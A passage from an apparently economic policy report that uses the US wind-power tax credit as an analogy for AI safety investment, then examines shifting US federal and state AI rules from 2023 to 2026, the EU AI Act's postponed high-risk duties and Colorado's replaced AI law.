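Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, finds that doubts about whether the tax credit would be renewed made wind developers invest sooner. This is compatible with Barradale's argument because the two effects occur at different times. Developers rush to invest before the credit expires, as Hassett and Metcalf's model predicts, and the bargaining problem stalls them after it lapses.

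Chen modelled how developers with permission to connect to the grid decided whether to build or wait for better turbines. Chen estimates that developers deciding in 2011 put the chance of renewal at only about 30 per cent. If they had been sure of renewal, they would have started 52.7 per cent fewer projects that year, and the yearly number from 2012 to 2018 would have been 24.1 per cent higher on average. The total over the whole period would have been about the same.

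The rush still did harm, because turbines were improving quickly. Chen estimates that without the uncertainty, total capacity would have been 6.3 per cent higher, output 8.7 per cent higher, and the benefits to society, after subtracting costs and subsidies, $5.9 billion greater. Alternatively, the government could have cut the subsidy by about 9 per cent without making society worse off. A short-lived credit for AI safety tools could do similar harm by encouraging developers to buy evaluation tools just before better ones arrive.

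Chen inferred developers' beliefs by assuming that they were confident of renewal in a later period, when Congress had set out the subsidy several years ahead. In 2011 developers had another reason to hurry, because a separate federal cash grant required them to start construction by the end of that year. Chen's model includes the grant, but if it understates the grant's influence, it will make developers look more pessimistic about renewal than they were.

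Even a planned reduction in a tax credit can bring projects forward. EIA's *Tax credit phaseout encourages more wind power plants to be added* (2019) forecast 12.7 gigawatts of new wind capacity that year, more than in any of the previous six years.

Repeated rushes also discouraged suppliers from investing. A turbine factory needs many years of orders, so a one-year renewal does little to justify building one. Wiser and colleagues estimated that a longer extension could reduce the installed cost of wind power by 5 to 15 per cent, partly because more manufacturers would set up in the United States. Makers of specialised security equipment for AI facilities would face a similar problem if developers placed all their orders in the last months of a credit.

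### The 2022 credits and the 2025 law

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered support over a much longer period, with tax credits for wind and solar power, factories making clean-energy equipment, and electric vehicles. Congress curtailed these credits in July 2025 in a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

The new law ended the credits for buying electric vehicles in the third quarter of 2025. Wind and solar projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 generally keep their credits. A project that starts later must begin producing power by 31 December 2027 to qualify. The law also brought forward the end of the credit for manufacturing finished wind components.

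The best running record of investment is the Clean Investment Monitor, a joint project of the research firm Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026) puts clean-energy and transport investment at $59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent less than a year earlier. This was the fourth year-on-year decline in a row.

The comparison exaggerates the decline because buyers had rushed to claim the electric-vehicle credits in the third quarter of 2025. Electric-vehicle sales reached a record that quarter and were 42 per cent lower a year later. That drop accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in total investment. Over the same year, investment in large solar and storage projects rose by 3 per cent, while investment in wind fell by 40 per cent.

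The early figures also need to be treated with caution. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) first put investment in the second quarter of 2026 at $75 billion, slightly higher than a year earlier. The later update implies about $61 billion, a decline from a year earlier.

Developers also cancelled projects they had already announced. The table gives figures for selected quarters as first published. The 2025 figures come from Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025) and, for the final quarter, from Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*.

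| Quarter | Energy and industrial projects cancelled | Factories cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $7bn | $5bn |
| Q3 2025 | $2bn | $2bn |
| Q4 2025 | $9bn | $8bn |
| Q2 2026 | $17bn | $1.7bn |
| Q3 2026 | $8bn | $0.45bn |

Companies cancelled $12 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, while Congress was still debating the law. A year later, cancellations of energy and industrial projects reached a record $17 billion, but one hydrogen project accounted for $7 billion of that and storage projects for another $6 billion. The July 2026 deadline applied to wind and solar, so it cannot directly explain most of those cancellations.

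Companies found it harder to abandon factories they had already started. According to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026), the number of operating factories rose from 305 in early 2025 to 418 in the third quarter of 2026, even though the long-term outlook for demand had weakened. New commitments better reflect what companies now expect, and announced manufacturing investment fell from $11 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $2 billion in the third.

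Developers are also rushing to build solar farms to claim the expiring credits. Rhodium Group projects record installations in 2026 and 2027 because of this rush and growing demand for electricity. For 2030 to 2035, it projects between 8 and 52 gigawatts a year, compared with about 48 in 2025. Some of the solar farms being built now may therefore be ones that would otherwise have been built later, though gas prices and equipment costs also affect the range.

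### Repeal and other causes

No study yet appears to separate the effect of the 2025 law from the effects of tariffs, interest rates and demand, but comparing technologies gives some clues. Electric-vehicle purchases are the clearest sign of a response to the tax credits, because they peaked just as the credits ended. Some of the later drop occurred because buyers had bought early.

The fall in wind investment is harder to attribute to the repeal, because solar developers faced the same deadlines, yet investment in solar and storage grew. High interest rates cannot easily explain the difference either, since both kinds of project spend most of their money at the start. Wind developers faced separate problems, including permitting delays and government orders to stop work on offshore projects.

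Tariffs have discouraged solar investment, while growing demand for electricity from data centres and new factories has encouraged it. Prices in new solar power contracts rose by 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 as tariffs on imports began to take effect, according to pv magazine's *U.S. solar PPA prices rose in Q3* (2026). Developers may be building because power is scarce, because the credits are about to end, or both, so strong solar investment does not show that losing the credits is harmless.

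Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026) reports that factory investment worldwide fell 27 per cent from a year earlier, and that much of the recent weakness came from batteries in China. American battery investment fell 43 per cent, so the repeal may have made a global slump worse but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Protecting those who have started

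The wind credit always included one form of grandfathering. Once a farm qualified, its owner could claim the credit for ten years, even if Congress ended it for new projects. Barradale reports that investors treated the credit as certain for farms already operating. They had much less faith in a similar cash payment for publicly owned utilities, because Congress had to approve the money every year, and financiers rarely counted it when deciding whether to lend.

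A subsidy paid over many years can therefore encourage investment, provided that, unlike the running subsidy in the worked example, it survives a repeal.

In 2013 Congress extended the protection to unfinished wind farms, provided construction started before the deadline. Developers could either begin physical work or spend at least 5 per cent of the project's cost, and then had to keep making progress. This changed the timing of the rush. Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability* (2014) reported record construction activity at the end of 2013, although completed capacity had collapsed that year. The present rules for wind and solar may have had a similar effect, since energy and industrial investment stayed flat before and after the July 2026 deadline. Developers only had to start by then, so they could spread most of the spending over later quarters.

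The easier test gives developers more protection but less reason to build quickly. In the worked example, with a 25 per cent credit available only this year, building now is worth $52.3 million to the AI developer, more than waiting is worth, so it builds. If it could instead secure the credit by spending $5 million this year and decide on the other $95 million after the vote, the two plans would be equally valuable at a 30 per cent chance of repeal, and delaying the decision would be the better choice at any higher chance. A government that wanted the facility finished early would have to require more spending at the start or set a firm completion date.

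Retroactive renewal also protects developers, but it can come too late to change what they do. The wind credit expired again at the end of 2013, and Congress did not restore it until December 2014. To qualify, projects had to begin construction by the end of that month. EIA expected the renewal to lead to little extra building, so it mainly benefited developers that had already made their plans.

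### Paying for investment or output

In 2009 Congress let wind developers choose between the production credit and a credit worth 30 per cent of the project's cost. For a time, they could take the 30 per cent credit as a cash grant, which helped developers with too little taxable income to use a credit.

Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million. The investment credit pays $30 million once the farm is complete. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an output credit of $4.9 million a year for ten years is worth about the same. If the farm generates a fifth less power than planned, the output credit is worth $24 million, while the investment credit does not change. The output credit therefore gives the owner more reason to choose a good site and keep the turbines running. But if Congress were to cancel the output credit for existing farms after three years, the owner would have received payments worth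 only $12 million.

A government can pay for wind power by output because it can measure every kilowatt-hour, but a test facility has no comparable output. Paying for each test would encourage developers to run many cheap tests, including ones nobody needs. An up-front grant avoids this but gives the developer no reason to use the facility well. As a compromise, the government could pay most of the money when an inspector approves the building. It could pay the rest over several years under a signed contract, provided the facility remains staffed and in use.

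### Differences between wind farms and safety infrastructure

Wind farms sell electricity, and for many the credit is only part of their income. Chen estimates that about 22 per cent of the farms studied would have made no profit without it. If the legislature repealed the safety rule but kept a 30 per cent credit, the developer in the worked example would pay $70 million for a facility worth $40 million. A credit large enough to cause a surge in wind construction might therefore have no effect on safety infrastructure that has little use without the rule.

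The speed of the wind rushes may also be a misleading guide to how quickly AI developers could build safety infrastructure. A wind farm typically takes three to four years to develop, but construction takes only six to nine months of that. Wind developers could respond to a deadline because they already had land, permits and grid connections for many projects. AI developers don't have a stock of approved designs for secure test facilities that need only funding.

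Barradale's bargaining problem could arise if a specialist company built test facilities and rented them to AI developers. While it was unclear whether a construction credit would be renewed, the company would want a rent that covered its full cost, and developers might refuse to sign, hoping for a lower rent. A contract that set one rent with the credit and another without it would solve this more easily than it did for wind, because AI developers don't have to hide how much they are willing to pay from a utility regulator.

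Wind developers also had support from the states. By 2007, 22 states required electricity suppliers to get some of their power from renewable sources, and Barradale's respondents thought these requirements more likely to last than the federal tax credit. Because the states and Congress set these policies separately, either could end without ending the other. An AI developer that relied on a federal testing rule and a federal tax credit could lose both in a single act of Congress.

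## American federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Federal policy towards frontier developers has instead relied on executive orders, a proposed regulation, export controls and a voluntary accord. Presidents can change almost all of these without Congress, and often did so between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | Step | Legal form | Effect on frontier developers |
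|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | Executive order | Must report on their most powerful models |
| September 2024 | Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed regulation | None until final |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Executive order | Reporting duty ends |
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Executive order | No new duties; state duties in doubt |
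| December 2025 | Administration drops the reporting rule | Withdrawal of a proposal | None |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump declines to sign an order on powerful models | Draft order | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Government review for up to 30 days before release | Executive order | Voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Limits on two Anthropic models | Export controls | Anthropic takes both offline |
| Late June 2026 | Limits on an OpenAI model | White House request | About 20 approved partners get it first |
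| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Six companies promise controls and audits |

### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied mainly to government departments, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. But it also required developers to share safety test results with the government. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) explains that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

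In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting requirements for AI companies. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes a quarterly requirement for companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, or running clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Companies would have had to report their plans for the following six months.

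To comply, a developer needed a way to track its computing, a record of its test results and staff to write the reports. The developer would not have been able to recover what it spent on forms and procedures, but these cost little compared with a shielded building, and it could keep using the tests. Neither the order nor the proposed rule required private developers to build a secure facility.

If Biden's order had required safety infrastructure, a developer that began two years of construction on the day he signed it would have finished in October 2025, nine months after Trump revoked the order. The developer would have had some warning, because the Republican platform of July 2024 promised repeal. In the worked example, with a 50% chance of repeal within a year, building at once is worth $5.5 million to the developer and waiting is worth $27.3 million.

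Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration cancelled the requirement to share test results, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The proposed rule stayed on the regulatory agenda for another eleven months, although it was not binding. OpenAI was among the companies that had objected to it. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which reports on an investigation by The Lever, lists large donations that AI executives and investors made to Trump's political operation before the rule's final withdrawal. The timing does not prove that the money influenced the decision, since Trump had campaigned on repeal.

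In early 2025 a developer could reasonably expect four years of few federal demands. It would have been right for less than seventeen months.

### From voluntary review to release controls

The change began with concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release publicly because of its risks. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but pulled out that day.

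Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called him to object. Sacks feared that a later government could make the voluntary review mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called before the decision. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Technology companies had separately pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

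On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the review period as 30 days. The order encouraged early access but did not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tech Policy Press points out that both the May draft and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing, so the draft had already addressed Sacks's objection on paper. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

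A developer that wanted to take part needed a secure way to give government testers access to an unreleased model, and 30 days to spare in its release schedule. It could reuse the access system for other outside testers, so little of the money spent on it would be sunk. The 30-day delay would probably cost more than the system.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic had to take both models offline worldwide. Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. On 26 June the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies,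 but kept Fable 5 blocked without explanation.

OpenAI had objected to filing quarterly reports, and the government was now deciding which customers could use its latest model first. Anthropic, by contrast, had been asking for stronger safeguards, and its treatment suggests that supporting regulation did not protect a company from sudden controls either.

Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan has an obvious interest in a comparison that flatters his former employer, but a senior AI executive also told Politico anonymously that it was, in practice, a European-style licensing regime. The Biden administration sought export controls on chips and model weights for certain countries but never tried to block a release within the United States.

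Developers could do little to prepare, because the government had not published the standard they had to meet. In a letter seen by Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced significant progress. This suggests that security improvements can shorten a ban, but other developers cannot tell from it which ones to buy. Systems that check customers' identities and locations look like the safest purchase, because a developer could use them to enforce almost any access list and to combat fraud.

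The worked example gives a rough guide to preparing for a rule that does not exist yet. Suppose the government may require the $100 million facility in a year's time. If finishing late costs nothing, the developer should wait whatever the odds, because the facility is worth only $40 million until the rule arrives. If finishing late would cost $60 million, building the whole facility now has a positive expected value only when the chance of a rule is above 55 per cent. Spending $10 million now on design and site work has a positive expected value when the chance is above 16 per cent, provided it lets the developer finish on time. A developer that took the events of June seriously could therefore justify design and site work even if it thought a rule too unlikely to justify building the whole facility.

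The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish the contents or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). A smaller developer that had not seen the draft could not know what it might have to build.

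### What companies and investors said about planning

Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process" and that the industry wanted to avoid one-off licences. According to The Next Web, he said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework, which Washington could adopt by executive order or by statute. A statute would be much safer for a developer planning a building.

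Companies were also afraid to complain. One policy adviser who works with frontier developers described them as walking on eggshells, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that they worried about provoking export controls. Their public support for the government's policy is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with it.

Investors also had reasons to object. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. If he is right, unpredictable controls would make it more expensive for developers to raise money, including for safety infrastructure.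 Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, credited competition between developers for AI's rapid progress.

Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government had entirely legitimate security concerns but was probably overreacting. His new job gave him an interest in fewer limits on releases, though he said he was glad the White House had begun to take AI safety seriously.

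Erratic American policy may also drive away foreign customers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators warned in August that foreign buyers would delay using American models, keep them out of critical work or adopt Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Fortune that companies chose Chinese models mainly because of price, although he agreed that erratic policy made the problem worse. A developer that loses these customers has less revenue to protect by complying with American rules.

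All of these people were talking about releases, valuations or sales, and none described postponing a particular safety investment. Their statements therefore support only the general claim that unpredictable policy makes planning difficult.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the 308-word accord as voluntary.

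Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack into other systems. It also promised an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

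Most of the cost would be staff, auditors' fees and fitting monitoring tools to a company's own systems. Companies could reuse much of this work under a later law, but some might have to repeat it if the law prescribed one testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes text in which the signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. They also said they were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them.

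David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was no substitute for "hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom. The accord also leaves the government free to adopt other policies. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

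At a meeting with members of the task force on 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, and its board committee will aim to meet by then.

Four weeks is long enough to appoint a team and hire an auditor, but far too short to build anything. A developer could meet every date without starting on shielding, secure entrances or verification hardware. The timetable therefore encourages the safety spending that a company can most easily reverse.

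### State laws under threat

While federal policy changed, three states passed laws that do bind frontier developers. One of them, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its two main duties are to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

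New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also copied the California model in SB 315.

These laws mostly require documents, procedures and trained staff. Most of this spending cannot be recovered, but it is small, and a developer can adapt one incident-reporting system to all three states. The system would remain useful even if only one of the laws survived. If each law had an independent 30 per cent chance of being overturned, the chance of losing all three would be under 3 per cent. But a single federal statute could displace all three at once, so preemption threatens that investment more than a lawsuit against any one state does.

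In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court and put pressure on state legislators, as happened in Utah. In February 2026 a White House office called a Utah frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a house committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, much like SB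 53. A developer that had expected more states to follow California would have had to reconsider that expectation.

The federal government's best-known court challenge concerns a different kind of law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit against it, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the state has since replaced the law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. In late November it was still unclear whether either effort would produce a court ruling before Congress acted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

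In June 2026, two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a compromise draft that would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, later said of a three-year limit that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

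He is right about tools that age quickly. If a three-year suspension began on the day an investment was ready, a building that never ages would lose about a quarter of its rule-dependent benefit at the worked example's discount rate. A tool whose usefulness declines by 40 per cent a year would lose about four-fifths, so for its owner a temporary suspension is close to a repeal. Any similar duties in the federal law would reduce both losses.

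In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas include the main duties in SB 53. The word "new" might protect laws already in force, but a developer could not rely on that reading until Congress or a court confirmed it.

The companies argue for preemption on the grounds that they need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the view of Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. He thinks a harmonised national approach matters more than preemption, and that inconsistent rules fall hardest on smaller businesses. This is a fair point about rules that conflict, but it is weaker for frontier safety,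 where the three states have largely copied one another and the laws target very large developers.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate does not measure what state safety laws cost developers.

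### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump can still veto bills. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

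The result makes broad preemption less likely. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act into a minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

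For a developer that has already complied with SB 53, this version removes much of the threat to its investment. The developer's main worry would become stricter rules instead of repeal, and it might have to spend more, because the bill would add federal duties and leave states free to go further.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Time magazine expects no sweeping federal law soon, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Trump's veto power makes Time's forecast more likely while he is in office, unless a serious incident leads many Republicans to change sides.

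AI companies disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports industry-friendly candidates. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a rival group that wants more regulation. Each company may therefore be planning for a law that the other is trying to prevent.

WilmerHale, a law firm that sells compliance advice, tells companies to estimate the compliance costs of new bills as they advance and to build flexible programmes around elements that most proposals share, such as risk assessments and incident reports. This works for spending on staff and software, which a company can adjust every year. It is less useful for a secure building, because a flexible design costs more and the developer must choose a standard before construction starts.

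### Whether developers cut safety work after the revocation

ABC News, Gulf News and The New Republic cover legal changes and political donations in their accounts of the revocation. None of the accounts compares a developer's safety spending, staffing or testing before and after January 2025, so they provide no direct evidence that the revocation changed any of these.

Such a comparison would be difficult. The revocation ended the duty to give the government test results, which would have been an obvious record to use. It also freed every frontier developer from this duty on the same day, so there is no unaffected group like the coal plants outside CAIR. And because complying cost little, even complete accounts might show little change.

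In October 2026, three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". They knew the work, but they had just lost their jobs, and they may have meant the company's own rules. Their post also came more than twenty months after the revocation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026), but such statements are a poor substitute for spending figures. Any frontier developer had good reason to stay on friendly terms with a government that could restrict its models, and a company can praise a policy without changing its budget.

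Published safety policies are more specific, but they record only what a company intends to do. A developer can leave its policy unchanged while running fewer tests or giving testers less time. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so a detailed policy may reflect the law as much as the company's own priorities.

Better evidence would include the number of safety staff, the computing power they use and the hours of testing each model receives, all defined the same way each year. Auditors working under the September accord could collect these figures, but they report to company boards and their findings may never become public. Congress may learn more, as WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use subpoenas and to ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

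## Postponed AI laws in the European Union and Colorado

In 2024 the European Union and Colorado both enacted broad AI laws whose main duties would begin in 2026. Each changed its law shortly before those duties were due to take effect. Companies therefore had to choose between preparing for the original date and waiting, much as coal plant owners did while courts considered the pollution rules. The postponed duties mostly concern AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so companies spent money on documents, software and staff, and little on buildings.

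### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These are either stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, or parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the duties include managing risks and quality, writing technical documentation, logging the system's activity automatically and providing for human oversight. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

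The Act sets out these requirements in general terms and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, note that the European Commission had not yet adopted the standards that companies need in practice. A company could write its documentation and install logging early, but it could not be sure that an assessor would accept them. Some companies could not even be sure that the duties applied to them. In July 2026 the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

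### The new dates

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Under the proposal, the start of the high-risk duties depended on when standards arrived, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set those dates as the fixed start dates. This is easier to plan for because the duties can no longer begin early if the standards arrive sooner than expected.

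| Duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

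The delay became more certain in stages, so waiting was safest for companies that could prepare quickly. The European Parliament (2026) voted for amendments on 26 March and adopted the agreed text on 16 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June and that the official text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. A company that needed six months to prepare had to start in early February, before Parliament had voted, while one that needed two months could wait for the political agreement in May.

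Legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement in the regulation's preamble: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would oversee the rules. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise its cost significantly, though the preamble gives no figure for that cost. Mondaq also points to political pressure to help European businesses compete with less regulated American and Chinese companies, and concludes that both this pressure and the Act's implementation problems contributed.

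A company planning for 2027 needs to know whether missing standards or politics contributed more to the delay. If it was mainly missing standards, the new dates should hold once the standards exist, but if it was politics, legislators could delay the duties again. The regulation directs the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays", but some are due late, including guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish that guidance, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin, so companies still have a reason to postpone work that depends on it.

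There is little evidence on how companies responded. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven readiness, but give no figures. Those sources date from 2024 and 2025, and the Commission did not propose the delay until late 2025, so the hesitation they describe probably came mostly from confusion about the requirements rather than an expectation of delay. To measure the effect of the delay itself, researchers would need companies' compliance budgets from before and after November 2025.

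### Lighter duties and exemptions

The European Union also changed some of the duties. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now have to support that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A company that had paid for demanding courses and tests may have bought more than the law now requires. More small companies can also use a simplified quality-management system, but the change came too late for any that had already built a full one.

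Legislators removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and told the Commission to add similar requirements to the separate machinery rules by August 2028. Until new standards arrive, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. Their early work should therefore remain largely useful, although they may have to reorganise the paperwork.

A grandfathering clause further reduces the value of complying early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The 16-month delay gives companies more time to bring standalone systems to market under this exemption. The maker of a stable product may never need to comply, while software that changes often will soon lose the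 exemption. The clause also discourages major redesigns that would make a system safer, because they would bring it under all the duties.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. Developers must document these models. For the most powerful ones, they must also run evaluations, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 regulation did not defer them. In August 2026, as originally planned, the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

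A frontier developer that had postponed this work in the hope of a general delay would have guessed wrong. The difference may partly be due to which supporting documents were ready. Developers of general-purpose models have had a code of practice to follow since July 2025, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. A company trying to predict a delay could therefore check whether such documents are on schedule. But this is only one law, and legislators may also have been more reluctant to suspend duties that were already in force.

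The same regulation that delayed the high-risk duties strengthened supervision of some frontier developers' products. The Commission's AI Office can now inspect premises and demand access to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enforce its orders with daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers need adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result of using their system, and these may include filters and training the model to refuse. A developer that had already paid for these safeguards had less to do before the ban began.

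### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It required developers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, called deployers, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Mondaq, the duties included impact assessments, risk-management programmes, annual reviews and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act and immediately asked the legislature to revise it, so companies knew from the start that it might change.

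Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The legislature moved the date to 30 June in a special session, and in March 2026 a working group published a draft replacement. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

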